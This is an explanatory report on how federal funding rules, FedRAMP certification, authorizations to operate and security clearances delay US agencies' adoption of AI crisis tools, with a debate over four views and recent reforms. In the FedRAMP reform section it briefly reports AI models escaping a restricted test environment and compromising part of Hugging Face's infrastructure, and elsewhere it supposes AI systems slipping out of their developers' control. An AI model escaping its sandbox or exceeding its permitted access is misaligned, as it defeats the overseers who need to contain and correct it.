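# Procurement, Security Authorization and Clearance Barriers to US Government Use of AI in a Fast AI Emergency

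## The approvals an AI tool must pass before officials can use it

A US federal agency must meet several requirements before it can use an AI tool, whereas a private firm might subscribe and start work the same afternoon. The agency must have money for the tool and a contract with its maker, and a senior official must accept the security risk of running it. The tool may also need permission to join a government network, and the people who use or maintain it may need security clearances. Different officials make these decisions under different rules, and almost any refusal prevents the agency from using the tool.

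The agencies built this system for ordinary times, and a fast AI emergency would test it. Such an emergency is a dangerous situation, caused by advanced AI, that develops over days, weeks or a few months, such as an AI-driven cyberattack spreading through hospitals and power companies, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. Officials facing one might want an AI crisis tool, meaning an AI system that helps them detect, understand, forecast or respond to an emergency. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that government must build in advance the capacity to handle these events. Even if buying became easy, agencies would still have to train staff, vet new experts and update complicated systems. Vaintrob also warns that careless adoption has its own dangers.

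Tools of roughly this kind already exist. The Department of Energy uses AI from Dataminr to flag incidents near its nuclear security sites and speed up emergency reporting, according to FedScoop. Breaking Defense (2025) described Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, as likely to pull key details from masses of reports and draft plans for staff officers to review. The Army's experimental COA-GPT drafts possible courses of action for battlefield commanders. The aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) lists similar tasks among the promising uses of AI in civilian disasters: synthesizing information for decisions, planning, and coordinating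 operations.

In a hypothetical example, a crisis team at a civilian agency wants a tool that merges incident reports from hospitals, utilities and other agencies into one timeline, marks where the reports conflict, and drafts options for the team's leaders. A company sells such a tool as a cloud service, which runs on computers outside the agency, and everyone on the team agrees it would help.

### From the budget to the user's desk

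Agency managers decide whether to pay for the tool, but they can spend only what Congress has given them. *Contract Funding*, a part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), forbids officials to commit more money than is available, or to commit it before Congress appropriates it, unless a law allows it. This rule protects Congress's control over spending. An official who ignored it to get the tool sooner would be acting unlawfully, even with a good reason.

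The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is, according to its *Foreword*, the primary regulation for executive agencies buying goods and services with appropriated funds. Under the FAR, only a contracting officer can sign the contract, not the leader of the crisis team. The section headed *Authority* lets these officers bind the government within written limits, and only after they have made sure that the purchase meets every legal requirement, "including clearances and approvals". The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's information technology agency, tells program managers to settle data ownership, legal jurisdiction and the reporting of security incidents in their cloud contracts. A crisis team that skipped those clauses might find out during an emergency that the vendor had no duty to tell it about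 a break-in.

Security approval involves two decisions, one about the vendor's service and one about the agency's use of it. FedRAMP, the government-wide program that assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse the result, examines and certifies the service. It grades certifications by how much assurance information the vendor supplies. Only the agency can make the second decision. According to FedRAMP, the agency's official accepts the risk of using the service with specific information, settings and connections to other systems.

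That second decision is the authorization to operate, or ATO. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *authorization to operate*, defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency's mission and reputation, individuals, other organizations and the nation. An ATO therefore means that an authorized official has reviewed the remaining risk and accepted it on the agency's behalf, not that the system is safe.

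Much of the work is preparing the information that person needs to decide. The agency first rates its own system low, moderate or high, according to the harm it would suffer if the information were leaked, altered or unavailable. For the crisis team, a leak could give an attacker a list of the hospitals with the weakest defenses, a forged report could send help to the wrong city, and an outage could leave the team without information it needs. Under FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the agency then compares certified services, configures the one it chooses, and tests it in place. The tests check that staff accounts work, that activity logs reach the agency's security monitors, and that staff can recover from an incident. The finished authorization states the approved use, the information covered, the required settings and any restrictions. If the crisis team's ATO covered hospital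 incident reports, it might not cover a live feed from a power company's control room.

Connecting a tool to a network creates a different risk, because a weak tool endangers everyone else on the network. In a civilian agency, the ATO addresses much of this risk, since it covers the tool's connections to other systems. The Pentagon requires more steps. DISA first gives the vendor's service a provisional authorization at an Impact Level (IL), a point on the Pentagon's scale for cloud systems that runs from public information up to secret. The program manager who wants the service must still obtain an ATO, register the service's traffic, put the system on the Pentagon's list of permitted connections, apply for connection approval, and name a certified team to defend it. The Pentagon requires these steps because the connection in effect extends its network boundary to the vendor's equipment,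 so an intruder who got into the vendor's service would be much closer to military systems.

When classified information is involved, people need approval too. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a security clearance as a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The sponsoring agency usually makes this determination after a background investigation, and generally only for US citizens. A cleared person also needs a reason to see the particular information and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Clearance levels are based on the damage that disclosure would do to national security: "damage" for confidential, "serious damage" for secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret.

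The vendor also needs a clearance if its staff will handle classified material. Under the federal rule *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a company cannot apply for its own clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the responsible security agency then reviews matters such as foreign ownership and the company's record of lawful conduct. An AI company with the best model available may still have no employee who is allowed to look at the crisis team's secret reports when the tool misreads them.

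Training is the last step, and no single body approves it. FedRAMP tells agencies to identify the necessary training and operating procedures at the start, along with the technical protections. Training helps keep the tool's errors from affecting final decisions. Suppose the tool merges two hospital outages into one because the reports use similar wording. An analyst who hasn't been trained to check the original reports may pass the error to the people deciding where to send help.

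Memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which are binding instructions to agencies, affect all these steps. One of them, numbered M-24-15, governs how agencies use FedRAMP. Others impose extra checks on AI that forms the principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The crisis team's tool is a borderline case because it only drafts options, but officials in a hurry may adopt its draft as their decision.

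### What can overlap and what must wait

Some of these steps can be done in advance or at the same time. A vendor can earn its FedRAMP certification before the crisis team has heard of the product. Because the certification is meant to be reused, FedRAMP's (2026) rules bar agencies from demanding extra security material from a certified vendor unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. While managers look for money, the crisis team can define the work, rate its system and plan its training. Under *Contract Funding*, a contracting officer who lacks written assurance of funds can still sign if the contract is expressly conditional on the funds becoming available.

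Clearances can also overlap. A rule in the eCFR lets the government process clearances for a company and for the employees who will work on a bid at the same time. A companion rule, in the copy kept by CustomsMobile, lets an agency award the contract before the company's clearance is granted. The Pentagon's network registrations and its ATO are also part of the same process, and a program manager can prepare them together.

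Some barriers remain however early the paperwork starts. Unless a law provides otherwise, no official can commit money before Congress appropriates it. A vendor cannot begin the classified parts of a contract until it has a company clearance, and each employee working on those parts needs a personal clearance too. The crisis team cannot put its incident reports into a certified cloud service until the agency has completed the authorization to operate (ATO). The ATO requires the longest sequence of steps. The agency must get lawful access to the service, configure it and test it before an official can review the results. A large team of security staff could shorten each step, but the steps would still have to happen in that order.

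The one partial way around these approvals is a short pilot, which an agency's policies may allow with public information or information whose loss would do negligible harm. The crisis team could use a pilot to learn whether the tool handles conflicting reports well. But FedRAMP states that a pilot waives none of the requirements on authorization, privacy, acquisition or records, so the team could not move from the pilot to real use just because an emergency had begun.

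### Public, sensitive and secret data

How much of the approval sequence applies depends more on what officials put into the tool than on the product itself. In FedRAMP's example, the program covers developers' use of an AI coding assistant on a private code repository but not on code that is already public. Only the agency using the tool decides which case applies.

An analyst on the crisis team who asks a public chatbot to summarize news reports therefore takes the lightest approval route. FedRAMP treats public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok like search engines, provided that users enter only public or non-sensitive information. The analyst doesn't have to wait for a FedRAMP certification, but the policies of the analyst's agency still apply. Questions can also be sensitive even when the documents are not. For example, asking which of three named dams would be worst to lose tells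 an outside company something about what the government fears.

Once the team wants to load the hospitals' confidential reports into a shared cloud service, the service needs FedRAMP certification and the agency's system needs an ATO, because FedRAMP covers shared cloud services that search an agency's internal documents. A Pentagon team would also need the network approvals and a service with a provisional authorization at Impact Level 4 or 5, the levels for controlled unclassified information.

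Using secret intelligence about the attackers would require a separate installation. FedRAMP's legal remit covers only unclassified information, though the Pentagon uses its high security baseline as a starting point for secret systems. DISA restricts Impact Level 6, the level for information up to secret, to government-only clouds that either stand alone or connect to secret networks. A service on the open internet cannot qualify. Someone has to install the model inside such a cloud, and its users need clearances. DISA's guide does not cover information above secret, which falls under other Pentagon policies. A crisis tool that must combine news reports, hospital data and intelligence may therefore have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. Thunderforge's developers took on a similar problem. Breaking Defense reported that the system would handle classified information at multiple levels.

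### Agreement, authorization and use

News about government AI often concerns signed agreements, which may fix a price, let agencies place orders, or commit a vendor to build something. The General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, runs a program called OneGov that spares agencies from each negotiating the same software contract. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that this is useful. Each agency that buys at the agreed price must still issue its own authorization to operate (ATO).

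An authorization allows officials to use a tool but doesn't ensure that they will. The crisis team might have a signed contract and a valid ATO while its analysts still merge reports by hand, because nobody has given them accounts or shown them what the tool gets wrong. Brookings found that staff had limited incentives to take even the government's existing AI training, given the other demands on their time.

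The real tools described earlier were at different stages when their sponsors described them. Thunderforge was a newly announced project, and its sponsors had described what it would do. COA-GPT was an experiment. The Energy Department listed its incident tool as first deployed in January 2025. Agencies' 2025 inventories listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, and Brookings calculated that nearly 60 percent of those with deployment information were still pilots or had not yet reached deployment. These figures rely on uneven self-reporting by agencies, and the Pentagon does not have to report. An entry marked as deployed also does not show how many people use the tool.

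## Four views on whether approval delays would leave government unprepared

Most people who argue about these approvals have ordinary government work or war in mind, and few write about emergencies that AI itself causes, but their arguments still apply to the crisis team. Suppose the team sees the first signs of an AI-driven attack on hospitals and decides to get the tool that merges incident reports. Whether the tool arrives in time depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time runs from an agency's decision to get a tool until staff can use it for real work. Warning time runs from the first sign that officials recognize until it is too late for a response to help. Some people expect lead time to be longer and see a serious danger in that. Others think that reforms are shortening it, that the checks are worth the wait, or that government would be slow even without them.

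### Slow adoption is itself a danger

Vaintrob argues that the government should adopt AI steadily now because it will not be able to do so quickly later. AI may cause fast, technically complicated crises that normal levels of government competence may not be enough to handle. Her examples include companies releasing models that nobody can control, and large-scale conflict between countries. An agency could use AI to follow events and check whether companies obey the rules, but only if it already had the staff, data and computer systems for that work.

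Vaintrob doesn't expect agencies to catch up on their own, because much of what slows them down is older than AI. She lists scarce technical staff, convoluted procurement, outdated systems and legal burdens. Agencies also rarely reward officials for taking the risk of trying a new tool. AI adds another difficulty because it needs well-organized data, and agencies keep much of theirs under inconsistent rules or only on paper. Companies, meanwhile, must keep up with their competitors, and those that use AI well gain money and experience that make the next use easier.

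Vaintrob concludes that even a constant delay could leave government further and further behind. If an agency always uses models that are one year old, the gap between its models and the newest ones equals the past year's rise in capability, so the gap grows whenever the yearly rise does. For example, if some measure of capability goes from 1 to 4 to 16 in successive years, the agency is 3 units behind in the second year and 12 units behind in the third.

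In both years the agency's model has a quarter of the newest model's capability, so the relative gap hasn't changed. How much the gap matters depends on the job. Some jobs only require a model to meet a fixed standard. If last year's model can already merge hospital reports into a timeline reliably, a crisis team loses little by using it. The gap matters more where the government has an opponent. If attackers use the newest models to find flaws in hospital software, defenders with last year's model may find the same flaws too late. A fast AI emergency could easily involve both kinds of work.

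Vaintrob also thinks that delay now makes a reckless rush more likely later. After a crisis or an embarrassing failure, leaders might order agencies to automate quickly, and the agencies might then skimp on testing and security. The later this happened, the more capable the systems on sale would be, and so the more dangerous to run without testing. Agencies would also have little power to bargain if only a few companies still made the best systems. On this account, an agency that waits will still take on the risks of AI, but with less time to prepare.

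But she also warns that AI in government could fail badly, expose sensitive data or give too much power to whoever controls it, and she wants officials to judge each measure separately. The best measures, such as letting one agency's authorization carry over to another, help with both speed and safety. Defenders of the present checks have to answer her argument that agencies will drop a burdensome safeguard if they lack the capacity to comply with it, which is most likely in a crisis.

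Her evidence that government lags, published in April 2025, was suggestive and is now old. It included surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did, and a finding that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. She acknowledged that the gap might not widen if AI adoption became a top national priority. The Trump administration has since tried to make it such a priority.

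### Reform is removing the delay

In July 2025 the administration released *America's AI Action Plan*, which presented AI as a way to make government more responsive. According to Brookings, the plan joined a series of executive orders and OMB memoranda that push agencies to adopt AI faster, partly by working with private companies and simplifying purchases. The officials carrying out this policy agree with Vaintrob that the old approvals were too slow, but unlike her, they think the problem is on its way to being solved.

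On the civilian side, their best evidence is FedRAMP 20x, a faster certification process that FedRAMP announced in March 2025. It requires vendors to supply measured results instead of long narratives about their security. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the AI company Perplexity had earned the first Class C certification, roughly the old moderate level, under the full new rules. Nearly 100 other products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. FedRAMP acknowledged that it took more than 17 months from announcing 20x to issue the first certification in Class A, the new entry level. But much of that time went into designing and piloting the process, which later vendors do not have to wait for. FedRAMP also said that agencies were already widely using products with pilot certifications, but it lacked the data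 to show this.

These officials deny that they are trading security for speed. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said in July 2026 that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies had protested that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Waterman was speaking after AI models had escaped a restricted test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reformers have a good point, because a security file that an assessor approved last year is weak evidence that a vendor can fix a new flaw this week.

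Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used stronger language, calling barriers to authorization, testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with them. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the board would meet monthly and could waive any non-statutory requirement that slowed AI delivery. The strategy also directed the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, within 30 days of their release, as Kane and Chaudhry explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

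The Pentagon also already uses AI on a large scale. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its roughly 3 million personnel. By the following September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer, as reported in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. This suggests a reply to Vaintrob that goes beyond faster paperwork. Staff who already have a capable general-purpose model may not need to buy anything when an emergency starts, because they can use that model for the new job. The reply works only where the existing authorization covers the data and connections that the job needs.

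A count of users doesn't show what they used the platform for, and the Pentagon has shown less progress on its more ambitious plans. It set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. The Pentagon's aims also differ from those of someone planning for an AI emergency. The strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, opens with the president's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The Pentagon could fully achieve that goal while a civilian crisis team was still waiting for its AI tool.

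### The checks are protection, and haste is the larger risk

Critics of rapid adoption fear that the AI will fail, or that it will work well for officials who misuse it.

Kane and Chaudhry mainly worry about AI failures. They call the removal of many Pentagon barriers long overdue, but object that the Pentagon has sped up deployment without building a matching ability to test what it deploys. The Pentagon could test its older AI systems once and then rely on them for years because each did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. Operators may also trust a model more than they should when it recommends a target in fluent prose with exact coordinates. If they instead learn that nobody has worked out how the model fails, they may stop using it, and then the 30-day rule will have achieved nothing.

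To show how unreliable models can be, Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Even a model with a low error rate is hazardous if its users don't know when it is likely to be wrong, and a crisis team that received a new tool during an attack would have no time to find out.

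Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* comes from the same research group as Vaintrob's essay and is about misuse. It starts from the premise that governments will use powerful AI in war, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where outside checks are already weak. Contracts often forbid a vendor to retain data, so the vendor cannot see what an agency does with its model, and legislatures often lack access too. One remaining check is that governments need people to cooperate. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. AI systems in their place might have obeyed. Forethought considers this danger about as important as AI pursuing its own goals, since even a perfectly loyal system would be catastrophic if it served someone staging a coup.

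This is a serious worry, and an emergency would make it worse, because leaders often claim exceptional powers in emergencies. But it gives little support to the approvals that the crisis team faces, because an authorization to operate (ATO) deals with security risk, not with whether the agency's leaders will obey the law. Forethought mostly proposes new remedies, such as logs of how agencies use AI, systems trained to follow the law, and more capacity for congressional auditors. It treats slower adoption as a real drawback and prefers safeguards that add little delay. It also wants Congress and the courts to adopt AI faster so that they can oversee the executive branch. These positions are compatible with wanting FedRAMP to finish its work in a week.

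The critics' fears about current policy depend partly on how one reads National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, objected that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* found real restraints in the memorandum and in an executive order of the same week, including protections against models with undetected flaws. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum made the reliability and lawfulness of AI one of its four pillars but named no office to oversee this work and directed no money to it, which helps explain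 the disagreement.

Two more objections apply to Vaintrob's case in particular. The first is that an agency that cannot do its job without a company's AI has a reason not to restrict that company, even when the public needs it to. Vaintrob sees this danger too, and suspects that Microsoft already has some of this influence. She answers that agencies with their own experts and a choice of suppliers would be harder to capture than agencies that bought in a panic. That seems right about early versus late adoption, but it is less reassuring about whether to adopt AI at all.

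The second objection is that governments fail to control dangerous AI because they are unwilling to act, and no tool can fix that. A perfect timeline of an uncontrolled model's activities would not make a reluctant president order a shutdown. Vaintrob grants that poor judgment and polarization would also shape the government's response. Unwillingness to act limits what AI crisis tools can achieve, but the tools could still help willing officials who would otherwise fail because they do not understand what is happening.

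### Approvals are not the main limit

Approvals may matter less than all of this suggests. In April 2026, Brookings put a shortage of talent and a culture of risk aversion at the top of its list of bottlenecks to federal AI adoption, drawing on interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Several technologists who had turned pilots into larger projects stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Without that backing, Brookings suggests, even talented staff may fall back on conventional methods. A faster ATO would change little in such an office, because nobody would have applied for one. Budgets are also a limit, because agencies have to plan them long before they can know what AI will be able to do.

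However, Brookings does not show that approvals matter less than these other factors. It lists FedRAMP, the ATO and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) among the barriers that agencies face, but does not rank the barriers by how much delay each one causes. Ranking them would be hard because the causes overlap. If an ATO takes months because the agency has only two people who can assess an AI system, one could blame either the approval or the shortage of skills.

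In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organization called STABL, the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a more general theory. Their first two theses are that advanced AI is a transformative technology and that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than technical progress will. The other two are that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that society needs many defenses against AI's risks, above all resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

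Kapoor and his co-authors place this position on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligent AI to remove the obstacles, while those who take only the obstacles seriously treat today's institutions as fixed and insist that AI adapt to them. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously, and they think that few others do. Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Many people end the discussion there, but Kapoor and his co-authors go on to ask whether trials could be made faster and more efficient.

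The same question applies to an ATO, and Kapoor and colleagues count regulation among the bottlenecks, so their theory is hard to use as support for the view that approvals hardly matter. It does support a warning to reformers that a new model and a signed contract will not by themselves change how an agency works. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slower change can provide valuable time, and object only when people preserve the status quo for its own sake. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued similarly a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. If so, some of the delay that Vaintrob criticizes may be a sensible response to risk.

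Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. The case for having a crisis tool ready is therefore stronger for merging incident reports, which an analyst can check fairly easily against the originals, than for advising leaders on whether to disconnect a regional power grid, where the advice is harder to check.

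### The delay argument, premise by premise

The worry about approvals can now take the form of an explicit argument:

1. AI crisis tools would help officials in a fast AI emergency.
2. Approvals make lead time long for any tool that an agency does not already have.
3. Warning time in such an emergency would be shorter than lead time.
4. No shortcut, such as a waiver or a borrowed tool, would close the gap.
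5. So tools that are not in place beforehand will not arrive in time, and officials will go without help that they could have had.

Premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. Officials need time to decide that they want a tool and, after it arrives, time to do something useful with it. The tool helps only if those two periods plus the lead time add up to no more than the warning time. If officials have 60 days of warning, take 10 to decide and need 15 to get results, lead time can be at most 35 days. The Pentagon's 30-day rule does not guarantee a lead time that short, because the 30 days run from the release of a model, and a model is not yet a working tool with the agency's own data in it.

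| View | Premise it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption is itself a danger | None outright | Staff, data and systems take too long to build once a crisis has begun |
| Reform is removing the delay | Premise 2, and at the Pentagon also premise 4 | Certification is getting faster, general-purpose models are already on many desks, and a board can waive non-statutory rules |
| The checks are protection | Premise 1, for tools adopted in haste | An untested tool may mislead officials, and a powerful one may serve leaders who abuse it |
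| Approvals are not the main limit | Premise 2, as a claim about causes | Skills, data, budgets and habits would keep lead time long anyway |

If people who blame skills and budgets are right, premise 2 is false as it stands, but the tool still arrives late, because hiring people, like getting an ATO, takes longer than the emergency allows. They disagree with those who blame approvals about the remedy. In their view, an administration that abolished half the approvals would save less time than it hoped.

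Vaintrob has her own difficulty with premise 4, because she expects that a frightened government might rush to adopt AI and cut corners on testing. If that happened, the tools would arrive and the conclusion would be false. The natural repair is to say that no shortcut would close the gap *safely*. Officials would then have to choose between going without a tool and using one that nobody had properly tested. The amended argument should also appeal to many people who defend the checks. They object to haste, and the obvious way to avoid it in an emergency is to test the tools beforehand.

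Nobody in this debate directly denies premise 3. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt, but this need not imply a denial, because the obstacles that slow a federal agency may hardly slow an attacker. A criminal group that uses AI to attack hospitals, for example, needs no contracting officer or ATO. Whether warning time would be shorter than lead time depends on how particular emergencies would unfold and how long each approval now takes.

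## FedRAMP authorization: how it works and how long it takes now

A civilian agency that wants a commercial cloud-based AI tool generally needs the vendor to hold a FedRAMP certification, and until recently getting one could take more than a year. In *AI in Action* (2025), the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, named this slow and expensive process as one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption. Parts of the process have since become much faster. A vendor that already holds a certification can add a new model and tell agencies afterwards, but a vendor new to government probably still waits months.

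Since May 2026, FedRAMP has called its approval of a vendor's service a certification. The earlier term, authorization, was easy to confuse with an agency's own authorization to operate (ATO).

### The older process

In *Cloud Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, described two routes to certification. In one, a board of chief information officers from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA chose which services to review and approved them itself. Any other vendor needed a sponsor, an agency that wanted the service enough to do the work of approving it first.

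Suppose the company selling the crisis team's incident-merging tool had taken the sponsor route in 2023. It could first pay an outside assessor for an optional readiness report, which might persuade an agency that the company was prepared. Once an agency agreed to sponsor it, FedRAMP staff would meet with both to check that the company had plans for closing any gaps. The company would then finish its system security plan, a long document explaining how it met each control in its baseline. A control is a single security requirement, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, and a baseline is the set of controls for a given level of risk. When FedRAMP moved to the current edition of the federal control catalog in 2023, its baselines had 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high.

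The assessor tested the service and reported its weaknesses, and the company drew up a schedule for fixing them. The sponsor reviewed this material, questioned the company and the assessor, weighed the remaining risk and issued an ATO. FedRAMP's own staff reviewed the assessment only after the ATO was issued, and they could ask for more fixes before listing the service as certified. The assessor then retested the service every year.

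Vendors told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. Agencies said that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor anyone, and that some vendors came to them without understanding the process or completing their documents. Even with a good tool, a small company with no federal customers could easily get stuck, because it needed a federal customer to get the certification that would let it win one.

GAO also asked six agencies and 13 vendors what certification had cost them. Nearly all the agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, and the eight vendors that gave figures reported between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These figures are rough, and they don't all cover the same expenses. One vendor's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while another's $3 million included its staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades.

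FedRAMP (2025) wrote that in October 2024 the program was "operating in crisis," with final approvals taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. It had certified only a little over 350 services in 13 years, and the board route had been closed for nearly a year. In a September 2024 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2024) blamed the administration for closing that route before it had a replacement, which stranded companies that had already put time and money into the route.

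### The reforms of 2022 to 2025

Congress began the change with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, which put the program into law, replaced its old board with a new FedRAMP Board, and required OMB to issue guidance that agencies must follow. OMB did so in July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, rescinded all of the previous policy. The memorandum called for many more certified services, new routes to certification and more automation. It also said, in a passage FedRAMP later quoted, that the program should not push vendors into building separate versions of their products for government. This matters for AI because a separate government version can easily fall months behind the model everyone else uses.

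Some of the speedup came from running the older process better. FedRAMP completed 144 certifications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and cleared its backlog. It had completed 104 by late June, before it approved any service under the new process, 20x, according to FedRAMP (2025). It also reported that it was approving services within 30 days of submission. But on the sponsor route, those 30 days start only when a finished package reaches FedRAMP. By then the vendor has found a sponsor, written its plan, passed its assessment and obtained the sponsor's ATO, and those steps can take most of the year or two.

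FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, changes the earlier steps. It lets vendors apply directly, without a sponsor, and replaces much of the written security plan with Key Security Indicators. These are statements about a service's security that the vendor supports with mostly automated measurements.

Suppose a vendor must ensure that anyone who administers its service logs in with more than a password. Under the older process, the vendor writes a paragraph stating that every administrator uses a second factor, such as a hardware key, and naming the policy that requires it. An assessor reads the paragraph, interviews someone and perhaps looks at a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the vendor runs a program that checks every administrator account daily and publishes how many have a second factor, say 212 out of 212. If an engineer then creates an unprotected account, the count changes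 to 212 out of 213 the next morning, whereas under the older process the paragraph would stay on file, though no longer true, until the next yearly assessment.

The measurement is only as reliable as the program that produces it, so somebody has to check that program. If a vendor keeps its administrators in two directories and the program reads only one, it can report a perfect score while missing the accounts in the other. In its pilot of 20x at the moderate level, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when assessors examined the vendor's checking code, but that assessors were unsure how thoroughly they had to test.

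### The AI priority track

On August 12, 2025, the government's Chief Information Officers Council asked FedRAMP to put AI chatbots at the front of the queue. FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify, according to FedRAMP (2025), a service had to meet all five of these criteria:

- It offers the features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated management of accounts, access that depends on a user's role, and real-time analytics.
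- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing that a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the 24 largest agencies want it, or the Council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for 20x within two months of joining the track.

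GSA presented the two-month limit as part of a change "from months to a few weeks" and warned that the new priority would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

The track would do little for the crisis team's tool. It covers only conversational AI for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and a product that merges incident reports is not conversational and would probably not be used routinely. A specialized vendor would also struggle to show demand from five large agencies before an emergency made that demand obvious. The track could still help indirectly by giving staff access to a general model that they might adapt to the job.

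### ChatGPT Enterprise, from priority to moderate

The first service FedRAMP added to the track was ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organizations, on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete a low-level certification by early November but did not. On December 10, FedRAMP (2025) said that three prioritized services were likely to finish in January 2026, and GSA repeated the forecast on December 31.

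On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a moderate-level certification covering ChatGPT Enterprise and the platform programmers use to build OpenAI's models into other software. OpenAI (2026) mentioned no separate low-level approval. It may never have needed one, because FedRAMP had opened its moderate pilot to prioritized AI services as well as to vendors that had passed the low-level pilot. The process took nearly eight months from prioritization and ended a level higher than planned.

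The federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 13, 2025, explains part of the delay. In its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP said that it could not meet with vendors during that time to continue its reviews. But six lost weeks would move an early November date to mid-December, not to January or later. The rest of the delay seems to come from too much work for a small program. FedRAMP had received 26 complete packages in the low-level pilot, more than it expected, and had finished reviewing 13 when the pilot ended. It was still working through the remaining reviews when it started the moderate pilot on November 18. It had also taken on the outside assessor's job for the prioritized AI services, which it had never done before, and its director, Pete Waterman, was recovering from a heart attack. FedRAMP described these as general circumstances, not as reasons for ChatGPT's delay in particular,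 so how much each one contributed is a guess.

This case is discouraging for anyone hoping to certify a new tool during an emergency. OpenAI had one of the best-known products in the world, a recommendation from the Council and extra help from FedRAMP's staff, but it still missed the two-month target by a wide margin. Some of the causes were temporary, but another shutdown could happen during an emergency.

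The next model reached agencies much faster. On July 8, 2026, the Commerce Department cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 widely, ending a preview limited to about 20 vetted partners (Stan 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). Within 27 days, by August 4, the GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). OpenAI did not need a new certification.

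### How a new model enters a certified service

Vendors used to need the government's permission for any significant change to a certified service, which gave them a reason to keep a separate version for government and change it rarely. In *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), FedRAMP announced that vendors could notify agencies instead, and it hoped that most vendors certified under the older process would switch by the end of 2026. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, released on June 24, run to the end of 2028 and make the new system mandatory in stages, mostly during 2027.

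What a vendor must do now depends on the kind of change, as FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out:

| Kind of change | Example | Vendor's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | An ordinary software patch | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agencies' data to any new service | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
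| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that handles agencies' data in a new way, such as training on it or passing it to another company | Announce plans at least 30 business days before starting, confirm them at least 10 business days before, and report afterwards |
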